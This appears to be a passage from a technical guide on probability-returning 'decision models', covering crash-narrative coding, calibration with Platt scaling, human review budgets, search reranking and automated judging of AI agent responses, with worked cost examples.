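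鲍's Chinese news report, *速度是GPT-6 Sol的35倍！微软推出高速决策AI模型，36项测试准确率第一*, gives similar figures, but one of its chart captions puts the cost of classifying the same text several dozen times lower. Neither account gives an accuracy figure, the number of themes or how the researchers judged quality, so readers can't tell how far off any theme's share might be. The saving is also small for a single project. If each comment and the list of themes together take 1,000 tokens, sorting 10,000 comments costs 42 cents at Microsoft's price and 84 dollars at 200 times that price. The saving becomes important for millions of comments, or when researchers repeat the sorting each time they revise their themes.

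Revised wording could itself change the totals. In Microsoft's own test, according to 鲍, altering requests in eight ways changed 1.3% of the model's decisions on average. If 1.3% of decisions change, a theme's share can move by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### 2.4 million answers about car crashes

Police in Texas fill in a form for each crash and describe it in a few sentences. Safety offices count the fields on the form, but an officer may mention only in the description that a driver fell asleep or was looking at a phone. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used Jev to turn these descriptions into variables that an office can count.

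Jev answered 27 questions about each narrative: 16 yes/no questions, 8 choice questions and 3 score questions. Written criteria define what counts. For example, a driver's seizure before the crash counts as a medical episode even if the officer only suspects it, but an injury from the crash doesn't. Seven questions ask for details, such as the kind of medical episode, and the program uses those answers only if the matching yes/no question scores above 0.5. Without this rule, Jev would have named a kind of medical episode in 4% of the narratives where it had found no episode.

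The criteria also needed testing. An early version of the question about aggressive driving flagged police chases. After Rafe and Das explicitly excluded chases, it flagged 1 of the 13 narratives with pursuit language, down from 4, and the answers to the other yes/no questions barely changed.

Jev answered all the questions for 195,857 narratives for 30 dollars. Of these, 150,000 were a random sample, which yielded 2.4 million yes/no probabilities. The others came from searches for rare events, and Rafe and Das left them out of their estimates of how common each event is. At the same rate, all five million narratives would cost 774 dollars, compared with about 40,000 dollars for a mid-priced LLM. The questions account for most of Jev's cost, since each one adds 122 tokens and a typical narrative has only about 89. Adding one more question to the same request is therefore cheap.

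### Comparison with human coders

Three trained coders answered the yes/no questions for 400 narratives, using the same criteria and without seeing Jev's probabilities. Rafe and Das picked narratives from across the range of Jev's probabilities, because a random selection would have contained few doubtful cases, and then weighted the results to represent the random sample. They dropped the judgments on which the coders disagreed or were unsure, which left 2,416 judgments.

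About 90% of Jev's flags were right, and it found about 91% of the events that the coders found, for an F1 score of 0.908. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.967 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.885 on the same narratives. Jev did much worse on some questions. Only 29% of its flags for an unbelted occupant were right, and it found only 54% of the vehicle defects.

The police form would have been a misleading standard. On drug use, Jev's agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.96 out of 1 with the coders but only 0.48 with the form. Officers often write something in the text that they don't record on the form. The coders judged only what the officer wrote, so the study can't show how often the officer was wrong.

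Jev's probabilities were too high. They averaged 4.8% over all the yes/no questions, while the coders' answers implied 2.7%. To correct this, Rafe and Das used Platt scaling, which adds a shift to the stretching that temperature scaling does. For all questions together, the fit is roughly

```
logit(q) = −0.82 + 1.63 × logit(p),   where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))
```

Here p is Jev's probability and q is the corrected one. The correction turns 0.90 into 0.94, 0.50 into 0.31 and 0.01 into 0.0002. It reduced the calibration error from 0.023 to 0.007 on narratives that Rafe and Das had not used to fit it. Eleven questions had enough positive labels (at least 20) for their own correction, and ten of these improved.

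### A budget for human review

An overall error limit, like the 5% limit for routing, is useless for rare events. Officers mention phone use in about 0.8% of narratives, so a program that always answers no would be wrong only 0.8% of the time but would find none of them. Rafe and Das therefore set their target for the flagged narratives alone, requiring at least 90% of the flags that nobody checks to be right.

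They rank all narratives with a probability above 0.5 and look for the lowest threshold at which the flags above it meet the target. The program accepts those flags, and people read the others. The share that people must read is

```
H = 1 − max { c(t) : π(t) ≥ 0.90 }
```

where c(t) is the share of flags at or above threshold t, and π(t) is the share of those flags that are right. Because a threshold looks better on the labels that selected it, Rafe and Das chose it on one half of the labelled narratives and measured the result on the other half. Multiplying H by the number of flags per year gives the workload:

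| Event | Flags that are right | Events found | Flags to review | Reviews per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone use | 93% | 97% | 0.2% | about 12 |
| Medical episode | 78% | 91% | 14% | about 850 |
| Unbelted occupant | 29% | 100% | 64% | about 2,100 |
| Wrong-way driving | 42% | 68% | 72% | about 5,700 |
| Vehicle defect | 96% | 54% | 0% | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of this budget. Vehicle defect flags need no review because nearly all of them are right, but Jev misses roughly 10,000 narratives a year that mention a defect. Nobody reads unflagged narratives, so a safety office would need to check a separate sample of them to notice these misses. Some of the other figures are uncertain because the events are so rare. For example, the coders found only five unbelted occupants.

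The review budget also depends on which answers count as correct. If the police form is the standard, reviewers would need to check nearly every flag for eight of the nine events that have a field on the form.

### Estimating totals from probabilities

An estimate of a total needs no threshold. Suppose a company wants to know how many of 1,000 comments complain about waiting times, and a calibrated model returns these probabilities:

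| Comments | Probability of a complaint | Top answers that are yes | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 100 | 90 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0 | 90 |
| 600 | 0.02 | 0 | 12 |
| **1,000** | | **100** | **192** |

Counting only the most likely answer for each comment gives 100 complaints, about half the expected number. Each comment at 0.30 is more likely than not to be about something else, so "no" is the best single answer, but together these comments contain about 90 complaints. Adding up the probabilities counts those complaints too. If the comments are independent, the standard deviation of the true count is the square root of the sum of p × (1 − p), which is about 9, so the true count will usually be between 174 and 210.

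This works only if the errors in the probabilities cancel out. If the model returns 0.08 instead of 0.02 for the last 600 comments, the estimate rises by 36, even though the top answer for each comment stays the same. Classifying more comments doesn't help, because each one adds the same error.

Jev's uncorrected probabilities have this problem:

| Event | Share of narratives above 0.5 | Average probability | Share according to coders |
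|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle defect | 2.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Phone use | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Wrong-way driving | 1.4% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Pregnancy | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Counting was closer than averaging the probabilities for 15 of the 16 yes/no questions. The exception was vehicle defects, where the probabilities had a calibration error of 0.032 but the average was right because overestimates for some narratives offset underestimates for others. For pregnancy, rounding made the average too high. Jev never returned a yes/no probability below 0.01 in this sample, so narratives with no hint of a pregnancy contributed 80% of the total.

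Adding up probabilities becomes much more useful after recalibration. For crashes with injuries or deaths where the form recorded no phone use, Rafe and Das added up the corrected probabilities that the narrative mentioned it. This gave 1,334 crashes a year (95% interval: 1,091 to 1,522), in addition to the 732 on the form. For all nine events with a field on the form, the narratives added 10,747 to a total of 28,057.

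These additions vary in reliability, because the correction was fitted to narratives in general but the sum covers only those where the form is blank. The coders confirmed 99% of Jev's flags when the form also recorded the event, but 59% when the form was blank. With blank forms, they confirmed 90% of the flags for phone use but only 15% of those for unbelted occupants, so most of the 1,049 crashes that the sum adds for seat belts are probably errors by Jev.

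### When the true share changes

The same difficulty arises when an event becomes more or less common after calibration. Suppose a model gives a high score to 80% of complaints and 10% of other comments, and a team calibrates it in a month when 20% of comments are complaints. In that month, 24% of comments get a high score. Two thirds of those are complaints, compared with 5.3% of the comments with a low score, so the calibrated probabilities are 0.667 for a high score and 0.053 for a low score.

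Later, the company adds staff and complaints fall to 5% of comments. Now 13.5% of comments get a high score, and the average probability is

```
0.135 × 0.667 + 0.865 × 0.053 ≈ 0.136
```

If complaints fell from 20% to 5%, the company would estimate about 14%. If they rose to 50%, it would estimate 33%. In this example, the estimate reflects only 43% of any change. Rafe and Das explain that, in general, a correction fitted at one share pulls the probabilities toward that share.

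If 80% of complaints and 10% of other comments still score high, the company can calculate the true share of complaints from the share of high scores, as (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05. Otherwise it needs to label a new random sample. It can then measure how far the average probability in that sample is from the actual share of complaints, and correct the average probability over all comments by the same amount. If 5% of the labelled comments are complaints but the average probability in the sample is 13.4%, the company subtracts 8.4 percentage points from its estimate of 13.6% for all comments and gets 5.2%.

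In a follow-up study, *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models*, Rafe and Das (2026) extend this method. A second model, Kumo Tabular, reads the form fields of all 5.6 million crashes, Jev reads about 230,000 narratives, and human labels are used to correct Jev's probabilities. The correction now accounts for whether the form records the event, which addresses the problem with blank forms. For 2017 to 2025, they estimate that narratives mention phone use in 15,074 injury crashes, compared with 7,340 on the form. All 15 of their estimates agreed with a separate sample of human-coded narratives within the sample's margin of error.

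The follow-up also compares ways to spend more money. One more round of human labels would narrow the typical margin of error from 22.0% to 16.2% of the estimate, while having Jev read every remaining narrative would narrow it only to 21.2%. When a model can read texts this cheaply, the number of human labels limits the precision of the totals more than the number of texts the model reads.

### Models trained for one organization

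Trained classifiers beat Jev on bank messages when labels were available. *Narrow Decision Models*, written by employees of the software company Softplan, proposes a small decision model trained for one organization as a middle option between the two. Its example is a public legal office that receives court communications in Portuguese. For each one, the office must decide which unit should handle it, how urgent it is, and whether a court has issued an injunction or a fine.

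An organization can run such a model on its own computers, which matters when the text is sensitive. The Texas narratives went to TypeSafe's service without names or phone numbers, but 0.29% of the full collection still contained a date of birth. The organization also controls when the model changes, so a vendor's update can't create an apparent trend in its data.

The Softplan model reads a description of each option, so it can work with an organization chart it has never seen. Its design keeps the order of the options from affecting its answers. Shuffling the options in 905 questions changed none of its answers, but it changed 41% of the answers from an untrained LLM with 0.6 billion parameters. However, reading descriptions was not enough for good routing. *Narrow Decision Models* reports that the model found the correct unit for 38% of communications on four invented organization charts,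 compared with 15% for a keyword search.

Training on real documents worked better. The researchers trained the model on 32,000 legal filings of 28 types, which took 50 minutes on one graphics processor. On 9,092 other filings, its answers matched those of Softplan's existing LLM 91.2% of the time, compared with 90.2% for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The new model did better on rare types, with an average F1 score of 0.75 compared with the simple classifier's 0.37. An organization that cares only about common categories could use the simple classifier. However, these figures measure agreement with another model, and the test did not include Jev or any other general decision model.

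The test also excluded the documents that the LLM had labelled as unknown, which made up 87% of the collection. Most were certificates and notices that fit none of the 28 types. When the researchers ran the model on 60,000 of the unknown documents, it classified 58% as outside its list. At that rate, out of 1,000 incoming documents, the model would assign a type to about 365 of the 870 unknown ones and to at most 130 that really have one. Totals by document type would be badly wrong unless the organization first filtered out the unknown documents or trained the model to recognize them.

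A narrow model makes the most sense when an organization asks the same questions for years and can collect enough labels. Rafe and Das cite one such case, a study of Kentucky crash narratives with a single question, whether an earlier crash had led to the one described. People had reviewed about 16,000 narratives, and a classifier trained for the task beat prompted LLMs at a fraction of their cost.

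Labels are much harder to collect for rare events. If 0.2% of narratives mention a pregnancy, coders would have to read about 50,000 random ones to find 100 examples. A general model can flag likely cases for them from a written definition. It also suits work like the Xbox project if the themes change with each study, since researchers can edit a definition and reclassify the whole collection the same day.

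## Prioritizing items by score

A team with more incidents than engineers has to decide which incident to handle first. A program can submit a score question about each incident and sort the list by the answers. Nopanen gives the example of rating an incident as cosmetic, minor, major or critical. With these levels numbered from 0 to 3, the score is their probability-weighted average, as it was for the help-desk ticket's severity.

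The score can fall between two levels, so it separates incidents that share the same most probable level. Sorting a long queue by that level alone would leave many ties.

### Two incidents with the same score

Suppose a model returns these probabilities for three open incidents:

| Incident | Cosmetic | Minor | Major | Critical | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search is slow for some customers | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.20 |
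| The backup log has been empty since midnight | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| Customers in one country can't print invoices | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.40 |

The slow search is probably a minor problem. The empty log is either a harmless logging fault or a sign that the backups have stopped. A queue sorted only by average score ranks these two equally and puts the invoices ahead of both, although only the empty log could be critical.

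In the average, the levels are evenly spaced, so a critical incident counts as only three times as bad as a minor one. If an hour's delay costs nothing for a cosmetic incident, $100 for a minor one, $1,000 for a major one and $20,000 for a critical one, the expected cost of an hour's delay is $320 for the search, $460 for the invoices and $7,055 for the backups. Sorting by expected cost puts the backups first.

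The program can also trigger an alarm when the probability of the critical level passes a threshold. If calling an engineer at night costs 500 dollars and saves an hour's delay, which would cost 20,000 dollars for a critical item, the call is worth making when that probability is above 500 / 20,000, or 0.025. Both methods need the probabilities of the individual levels, which Microsoft's Logic Apps tool returns with the score.

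### Ranking search results

Search engines also have to put the most useful items first, and researchers can test them against large collections of human relevance judgments. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used such collections to test Jev and two open-weight decision models, Cloudflare's Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Perplexity's pplx-decider (27 billion).

The researchers began with eight collections from BEIR, a set of search benchmarks. The collections include COVID research, news articles and scientific claims. For each query, a keyword search supplied 100 candidate documents. The decision models evaluated one document at a time and assigned a probability to each of three relevance levels, and the researchers sorted the documents by expected level. They compared the results with those of FLAN-UL2, an open LLM, and three cross-encoders, models that process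 a query and a document together and return a single relevance score.

nDCG@10 measures ranking quality over the first ten results, giving more credit to relevant documents near the top. A document at position i contributes its relevance grade divided by log₂(i + 1), and the sum is divided by the sum for the best possible order. If a query has only one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document comes first and 0.5 when it comes third.

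Jev averaged 0.520 over the eight collections, compared with 0.505 for monoT5-3B, the best of the cross-encoders. This small lead comes from four collections, and Jev did not beat monoT5-3B on the other four. Pplx-decider averaged 0.548 and beat Jev on all eight. Whether decision models rank items better than specialized ranking models remains disputed. Zhuang and colleagues cite a paper by Dinzinger and colleagues titled *System One models are not better rerankers*.

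The experiment also shows why probabilities are more useful for sorting than written labels. FLAN-UL2 generated the lowest label for 4,793 of 5,000 query-document pairs in the COVID collection, so nearly all the documents were tied.

Decision models also produce ties. Jev's scores are rounded to two decimals, and the way the resulting ties were broken changed one of the study's conclusions. Moving from two relevance levels to three lowered Jev's average by 0.008 when ties were broken by keyword search order, but raised it by 0.011 when they were broken at random. A developer who sorts a queue by score should therefore choose a sensible rule for ties, such as putting the oldest incident first.

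In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, Tatar and Şener (2026) tested Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API on SciFact, one of the same eight collections. For each of 300 scientific claims, an embedding model picked the 50 most similar documents out of 5,183. The decision model then answered a yes/no question about whether each document was relevant. Sorting the documents by the model's probabilities raised nDCG@10 from 0.641 to 0.754 with OpenAI's model and to 0.780 with Jev. Jev's result is close to the 0.786 that Zhuang and colleagues measured on SciFact with a different first stage.

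Reranking with Jev cost about 0.16 cents and took 3.1 seconds per query, compared with less than 0.06 seconds for the embedding search. Doubling the number of candidates to 100 roughly doubled the cost and did not clearly improve the results. The decision model only reorders the candidates found by the first stage, so it cannot recover a relevant document that the first stage missed.

### Relevance scores above 0.9

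Good ranking doesn't require accurate probabilities. To test the probabilities, Zhuang and colleagues used passages that human assessors had graded for TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The assessors used four grades: irrelevant, related but not an answer, highly relevant and perfectly relevant. The researchers counted only the top two grades as relevant, gave Jev the same grade definitions, and added up its probabilities for those two grades.

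On 2,786 pairs from the 2021 collection, Jev was overconfident. Assessors judged only 66% of the pairs it scored above 0.9 to be relevant. The figure was 64% for FLAN-UL2 and 42% for MiniLM, the smallest cross-encoder. If an agent passed every passage that Jev scored above 0.9 to an LLM as evidence, about a third of them would not answer the query.

Jev also returned a relevance probability of exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of the pairs, and 158 of those were wrong. Each of these errors would make the log loss (the negative log-likelihood used to fit temperatures) infinite, so the researchers replaced 0 with one in a million, which gives each error a loss of 13.8. Together, they account for about 60% of Jev's total log loss.

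### A correction fitted on 2,257 pairs

Zhuang and colleagues corrected the probabilities with Platt scaling, the method that Rafe and Das used on the crash narratives. It multiplies the logit of each probability by one number, a, and adds another, b. A value of a below 1 moves probabilities closer to 0.5, and a negative b lowers all of them. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for example, 0.90 becomes 0.65, 0.50 becomes 0.38 and 0.10 becomes 0.17. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the assessors' labels on 2,257 pairs from the 2019 collection. They then applied the correction unchanged to later years and to four of the BEIR collections. For Jev, the results were:

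| Test data | Calibration error, before → after | Brier score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TREC 2020, same body of passages | 0.198 → 0.118 | 0.185 → 0.123 |
| TREC 2021, new body of passages | 0.211 → 0.100 | 0.213 → 0.147 |
| Four BEIR collections | 0.175 → 0.206 | 0.197 → 0.214 |

The correction carried over well to the next two years, although Jev's high probabilities for 2021 remained somewhat too high. On the BEIR collections, the correction reduced log loss but made the calibration error and the Brier score worse on average. This may be partly because the BEIR test counted every grade above zero as relevant, while the correction was fitted to a stricter standard.

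A correction from one task can worsen calibration on another. The correction for the crash narratives raises high probabilities, which would make Jev even more overconfident on the TREC passages.

### Order and calibration

Like temperature scaling on yes/no questions, Platt scaling with a positive a can repair calibration but leaves the order of the cases, and so the AUROC, as it was:

| Model | nDCG@10, average of eight BEIR collections | AUROC, TREC 2021 | Brier score, before → after |
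|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | 0.548 | 0.878 | 0.192 → 0.144 |
| Jev | 0.520 | 0.861 | 0.213 → 0.147 |
| monoT5-3B | 0.505 | 0.823 | 0.327 → 0.193 |
| Clef-flash | 0.502 | 0.836 | 0.202 → 0.172 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.486 | 0.811 | 0.280 → 0.177 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.474 | 0.831 | 0.237 → 0.171 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.469 | 0.766 | 0.476 → 0.188 |

MonoT5 and Clef-flash rank documents about equally well, but monoT5's uncorrected probabilities are much worse than Clef-flash's. After correction, most of the models have similar calibration errors, and pplx-decider and Jev, which have the highest AUROC, also have the best Brier scores. Their lead over the cross-encoders is less certain than it appears in the table, because Jev and bge-reranker scored almost the same on the 2020 pairs.

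The wording of the question had a similar effect. When the researchers asked Jev a simpler question with two relevance levels, its AUROC on the 2021 pairs barely changed, from 0.861 to 0.855, but its uncorrected Brier score rose from 0.213 to 0.322. After a separate correction for each wording, the Brier scores were 0.147 for the original question and 0.156 for the simpler one. A developer who edits a question template may therefore see almost the same order in the queue but quite different results from a threshold on the same scores.

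A team that takes the top 20 incidents every morning needs only good discrimination, because only the order of the scores matters. The night alarm, with its threshold of 0.025, also needs calibration. If only 1% of the incidents scored at 0.03 are critical, each call for one of them costs 500 dollars and saves 200 on average. Jev's rounding is also a problem this close to zero, because the nearest scores it can return are 0.02 and 0.03.

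Calibration can also affect the order if the program multiplies each probability by a value. Suppose a model gives a 210,000-dollar deal a 0.30 chance of closing and a 76,000-dollar deal a 0.80 chance. The expected values are 63,000 and 60,800 dollars, so the program ranks the larger deal first. If deals with those scores actually close 20% and 70% of the time, the expected values are 42,000 and 53,200 dollars, and the smaller deal should come first. The same problem arises when a program merges lists that it scored with different questions.

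### Where to cut the list

A search system also has to decide how many results to return. When the results go to an LLM, each extra passage uses tokens, and irrelevant passages can make the model's output worse. Always returning ten passages includes eight irrelevant ones if only two are relevant, and leaves out twenty useful ones if thirty are.

Zhuang and colleagues chose the length separately for each query by maximizing the expected F1 score. For a list of k documents, F1 is twice the number of relevant documents returned, divided by k plus the number of relevant documents that exist. The program knows neither number of relevant documents, so it estimates both by adding up the corrected probabilities:

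```
expected F1(k) = 2 × (p_1 + ... + p_k) / (k + sum of p over all candidates)
```

Suppose one query has seven candidates with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 3. Returning two documents gives an expected F1 of 2 × 1.7 / (2 + 3) = 0.68, three give 0.77 and four give 0.74, so the program returns three. A vaguer query has ten candidates with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. These also add up to 3, but expected F1 peaks at 0.49 with six documents, so the program includes documents at 0.3, which it left out for the first query. Adding a document helps only if its probability is more than half the F1 reached so far, so the best threshold depends on the query.

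On the 2021 collection, Jev's lists reached an average F1 of 0.638 with this method. Returning ten documents every time gave 0.506, and returning twenty gave 0.544. Using the assessors' labels to choose the best length for each query would have given 0.778. Among the other models, pplx-decider reached 0.658 and no cross-encoder exceeded 0.566.

Most of Jev's gain came from letting the length vary. With uncorrected probabilities, the expected-F1 method still reached 0.618, though its lists were slightly too long, averaging 28.6 documents, compared with 26.1 after correction. An ordinary threshold of 0.30, chosen on the 2019 labels, reached 0.630. The expected-F1 method has no threshold to tune, but its correction needs the same labelled pairs, so for this purpose alone a team could tune a threshold instead. Corrected probabilities are more useful when several parts of a program use them and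 weigh errors differently.

The test also left out documents that no assessor had judged, nearly half of the candidates. A working search engine has to decide about those documents too. If a smaller share of them is relevant than of the judged documents, lists cut by the same correction could contain more irrelevant results than the study found.

### Microsoft's tests

Neither ranking study included Microsoft-Decision-1. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft reported that in its tests the model found relevant information during service incidents better and faster than the LLM used for comparison. The report gives no figures, does not name the LLM and does not explain how Microsoft judged relevance. The test covered retrieval, so it is not evidence that the model can rank incidents by severity. The model's first version also did poorly on Shen and colleagues' questions with known probabilities,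 which is a further reason to test the model before setting an alarm on the critical level.

Microsoft (2026) also demonstrated the model ranking sales accounts. The application asks which action fits each account and how much priority the account should get, and compares the model's answers with those of the older LLM GPT-4o and a fixed scoring formula. On a routine set of invented accounts, all three methods produced the same ranking, so the formula alone was enough.

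In a second set, two customers had asked for a meeting. One had the larger potential deal but no approved budget, and the other had money for a pilot project. The formula treated both meeting requests alike and put the larger deal first. Both models put the funded pilot first, which was the demonstration's intended answer. The comparison used only a few cases, all written for teaching, so it can't show which method would bring in more sales.

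The application uses ordinary code instead of the score for some decisions. One customer had asked for no sales contact until 23 October, and the code enforces that pause whatever the size of the deal. It also refers one applicant to a person for review because nobody has confirmed the applicant's identity, even though the construction project is worth $3.1 million.

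## Verifying the output of other models

Developers also use decision models, called judges in this role, to grade what other models have written or done. Suppose a shop's AI agent answers the double-charge complaint with "I have refunded the second payment." A program sends the judge the conversation, the reply and the question "Does the reply follow the refund policy?" If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, the reply passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75. The judge receives only the text in the request, so it can't verify that the refund went through unless the program includes the payment system's response.

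Teams mostly run such checks on finished work, for example to compare two versions of an agent, but a program can also run them before an agent acts.

### Microsoft's test against 12 chat judges

Automatic judges are usually LLMs that read a response and write a verdict with an explanation. In the November announcement that made Microsoft-Decision-1 available as a judge in Foundry Evaluations, Kim and Qardahji compare it with 12 of these chat judges. The comparison used the same evaluators and labelled checks for all 13 models. Each evaluator is a program that tests one property, such as coherence or task completion. The comparison used the first version of Microsoft's model, not version 1.1.

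| | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Chat judges |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per call | 0.59 seconds | 2.1 to 9.0 seconds |
| Cost per 1,000 calls | $0.12 | $0.70 to $34.39 |
| Text written per call | about 2 tokens | 170 to 440 tokens |
| Verdicts that changed on a second run | 1.8% | 3.5% to 5.0% |

The times come from only 60 checks, sent one at a time to separate deployments, so Kim and Qardahji call the ratios between the times rough. The costs are estimates from token counts and list prices. For the last row, they ran 942 checks twice with Microsoft's model and with three of the older chat judges, GPT-5.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. They did not rerun the newer judges, which may be more stable.

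The chat judges take time to write their explanations, but these can help a developer find what is wrong with a response. Microsoft's model gives no reason for a failing verdict, so the reviewer has to find the fault without that help.

At the default threshold of 0.75, Microsoft's model caught 78% of the failing responses and passed 70% of the good ones. Only two of the 12 chat judges caught more failures. However, any judge can catch more failures by rejecting more responses, so a fair comparison needs judges that pass about the same share of good ones. At a threshold of 0.5, Microsoft's model passed 79% of the good responses, and four chat judges passed 78% to 80%: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Those four did better in this test, catching 75% to 78% of the failures, while Microsoft's model caught 69%.

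Kim and Qardahji also report that the results vary a lot between evaluators. A team that cares about a single property, such as whether an agent completed its task, therefore can't rely on the overall figures.

Microsoft's Copilot team also tested the model on chat and agent responses. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft described its results as competitive with GPT-5.6 Luna's and its processing as 100 times faster. Pogorelec gives no accuracy figures. Luna was one of the four chat judges that caught more failures than the model in the Foundry test, so "competitive" could still mean it trailed Luna by several percentage points. The speed gain is also much larger than in the Foundry test, where the slowest chat judge took 15 times as long as Microsoft's model. Different tasks or settings could explain this.

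Microsoft reported that scores in Microsoft Discovery, where agents evaluate experiment results and revise their plans, were 46 times more consistent than those from an LLM. Consistency helps a team compare experiments, but it doesn't establish accuracy, since a judge that gave every experiment the same score would also be perfectly consistent.

### When one response in ten fails

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many responses fail. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 responses and 10% of them fail. At a threshold of 0.75, the judge flags 78 of the 100 failing responses. It also flags 270 of the 900 good ones (30%), so 78 of its 348 flags, or about 22%, are correct.

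The table compares this with other rules. Each review costs 2 dollars, as in the help-desk example, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. The judge's 12-cent fee is too small to matter.

| Rule, per 1,000 responses | Failures caught | Good responses flagged | Flags that are right | Total cost if a missed failure costs $10 | Total cost if a missed failure costs $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | – | $1,000 | $6,000 |
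| Threshold of 0.5 | 69 | 189 | 27% | $826 | $2,376 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 78 | 270 | 22% | $916 | $2,016 |
| A person reads everything | 100 | 0 | – | $2,000 | $2,000 |

If a missed failure costs 60 dollars, the judge saves nothing compared with having a person read every response. If it costs 10 dollars, the judge saves money, and a threshold of 0.5 is cheaper than 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 90 flags, of which 9 catch real failures, so the extra reviews save money only if a missed failure costs more than 20 dollars.

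A better judge can be worth its higher price. At about the same number of false flags, the four stronger chat judges would catch 6 to 9 more failures per thousand responses than Microsoft's model does at 0.5. Even at the highest fee in the test, 34 dollars per thousand calls, each additional failure caught would cost less than 6 dollars before review. Volume doesn't change this comparison, because fees and failures grow together. A decision model's speed is harder to replace, for instance when a customer waits while the judge checks a reply.

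The share of a judge's flags that are correct depends on how often the responses it checks fail. At a threshold of 0.75, 72% of the flags are correct when half of all responses fail, but only 5% are correct when 2% fail.

The share of flagged responses is also a poor measure of an agent's quality. In the example, the judge flags 34.8% of responses when 10% fail, and halving the failure rate to 5% lowers the share of flags only to 32.4%. Developers can recover the true failure rate with the calculation used for the customer complaints, (0.348 − 0.30) / (0.78 − 0.30) = 0.10, but only if the judge's two error rates on their agent match those in Microsoft's test. Otherwise they have to measure these rates on their own labelled responses.

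### The probability and the verdict

Kim and Qardahji warn that the model's probability is not the chance that its verdict is right. Of 241 verdicts with a probability within 0.15 of the 0.75 threshold, 51% were right, compared with 74% of the remaining verdicts. Yet Srivastava wrote in the launch announcement that the model provides "a calibrated probability score for each option", and listed grading AI responses among its uses.

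The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a verdict at a threshold of 0.75 may not be the most probable answer. The refund reply fails the check with a probability of 0.70, but if that probability is calibrated, 70% of such replies are good and the failing verdict is right only 30% of the time. In general, if p is the calibrated probability that a response is good, a passing verdict is right with probability p and a failing one with probability 1 − p.

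A perfectly calibrated judge could therefore produce the result near the threshold. Its failing verdicts between 0.60 and 0.75 would be right 25% to 40% of the time, and its passing verdicts between 0.75 and 0.90 would be right 75% to 90% of the time. If 63% of the 241 verdicts were in the lower range, and the probabilities in each range averaged its midpoint, 51% of them would be right overall.

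Calibration also depends on the proportion of good responses in a collection. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 changed the verdict on about 9 in 100 failing responses and about 9 in 100 good ones, so the proportion of good responses in this range is roughly the same as in the whole collection. If 65% of a collection is good, about 65% of the responses in this range are too, which fits their stated probabilities. But in the example with 10% failures, 81 of the 90 responses in this range are good, so the stated probabilities are much too low. The same scores therefore can't be calibrated for both collections, as Molas argued with the example of spam.

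In a study reviewed by Tang and Zheng, Guo and colleagues found this problem when they tested Jev on detecting alignment failures, cases in which an AI system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 across all the benchmarks combined, but the median error on a single benchmark was 0.168, because Jev's average probability did not follow each benchmark's failure rate. Microsoft's launch claim is also based on a combined figure, the calibration score of 92.2 across 36 benchmarks that PyTorchKR reports.

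The 74% is harder to reconcile with the launch claim. A calibrated judge would be right at least nine times in ten whenever it gave a probability above 0.90 or below 0.10. It could be right only 74% of the time away from the threshold only if it gave many responses a probability between 0.10 and 0.60. The other possible explanation is overconfidence, which fits what Shen and colleagues found on their 3,537 questions. The launch claim may well hold as an average over Microsoft's benchmarks, but a developer can't assume from it that a 0.93 from this judge means a 93% chance that the response is good.

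Kim and Qardahji suggest reviewing the verdicts near the threshold. Reviewers would find errors quickly there, since about half of those verdicts are wrong. But if a team's responses resemble those in the test, about a quarter of the unreviewed verdicts will also be wrong.

### Choosing thresholds for a leasing agent

A threshold of 0.75 or 0.5 is only a default. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) examined how much a team can gain by changing it. The study used 100 logs of an apartment leasing agent's conversations and actions. People had labelled each log as passing, or as failing because of an error such as a failed booking or a missed handoff to a person. Six decision models returned a probability of failure for each log: Jev, Perplexity's Decider, OpenAI's Decisions API, Cloudflare's Clef Flash, and Liquid AI's d1 and d1-ultra.

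The services flag a log when its probability of failure is 0.5 or higher. Husain and Saha instead chose the threshold that gave each model its highest F1 score.

They also required an automatic alarm to be right in at least 80% of its flags (precision) and to catch at least 80% of the known failures (recall). Decider, d1-ultra and OpenAI's model could meet both conditions, and OpenAI's separated failing from passing logs best. Tuning the threshold corrected for a badly placed default and raised the scores of d1 and Clef Flash more than those of the other three, but both still fell short of the minimum.

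Husain and Saha recommend five-fold cross-validation to avoid a threshold that looks good only by luck. A program divides the logs into five parts, chooses the threshold on four of them, measures the result on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. If no threshold meets the minimum, the program should report that and leave the minimum unchanged. The tuning can use saved scores, so it requires no new model calls.

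Even so, 100 logs leave a lot of uncertainty. If 40 of them contained errors and a model caught 32, its measured recall would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 90%. Precision also depends on the share of logs that contain errors. If the model's precision in this example were also 80%, it would have flagged 8 of the 60 good logs. If it caught errors and flagged good logs at the same rates in a set of 1,000 logs, 10% of which contained errors, it would produce 80 correct flags and 120 false ones, so its precision would be only 40%.

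### Yes/no criteria and graded scales

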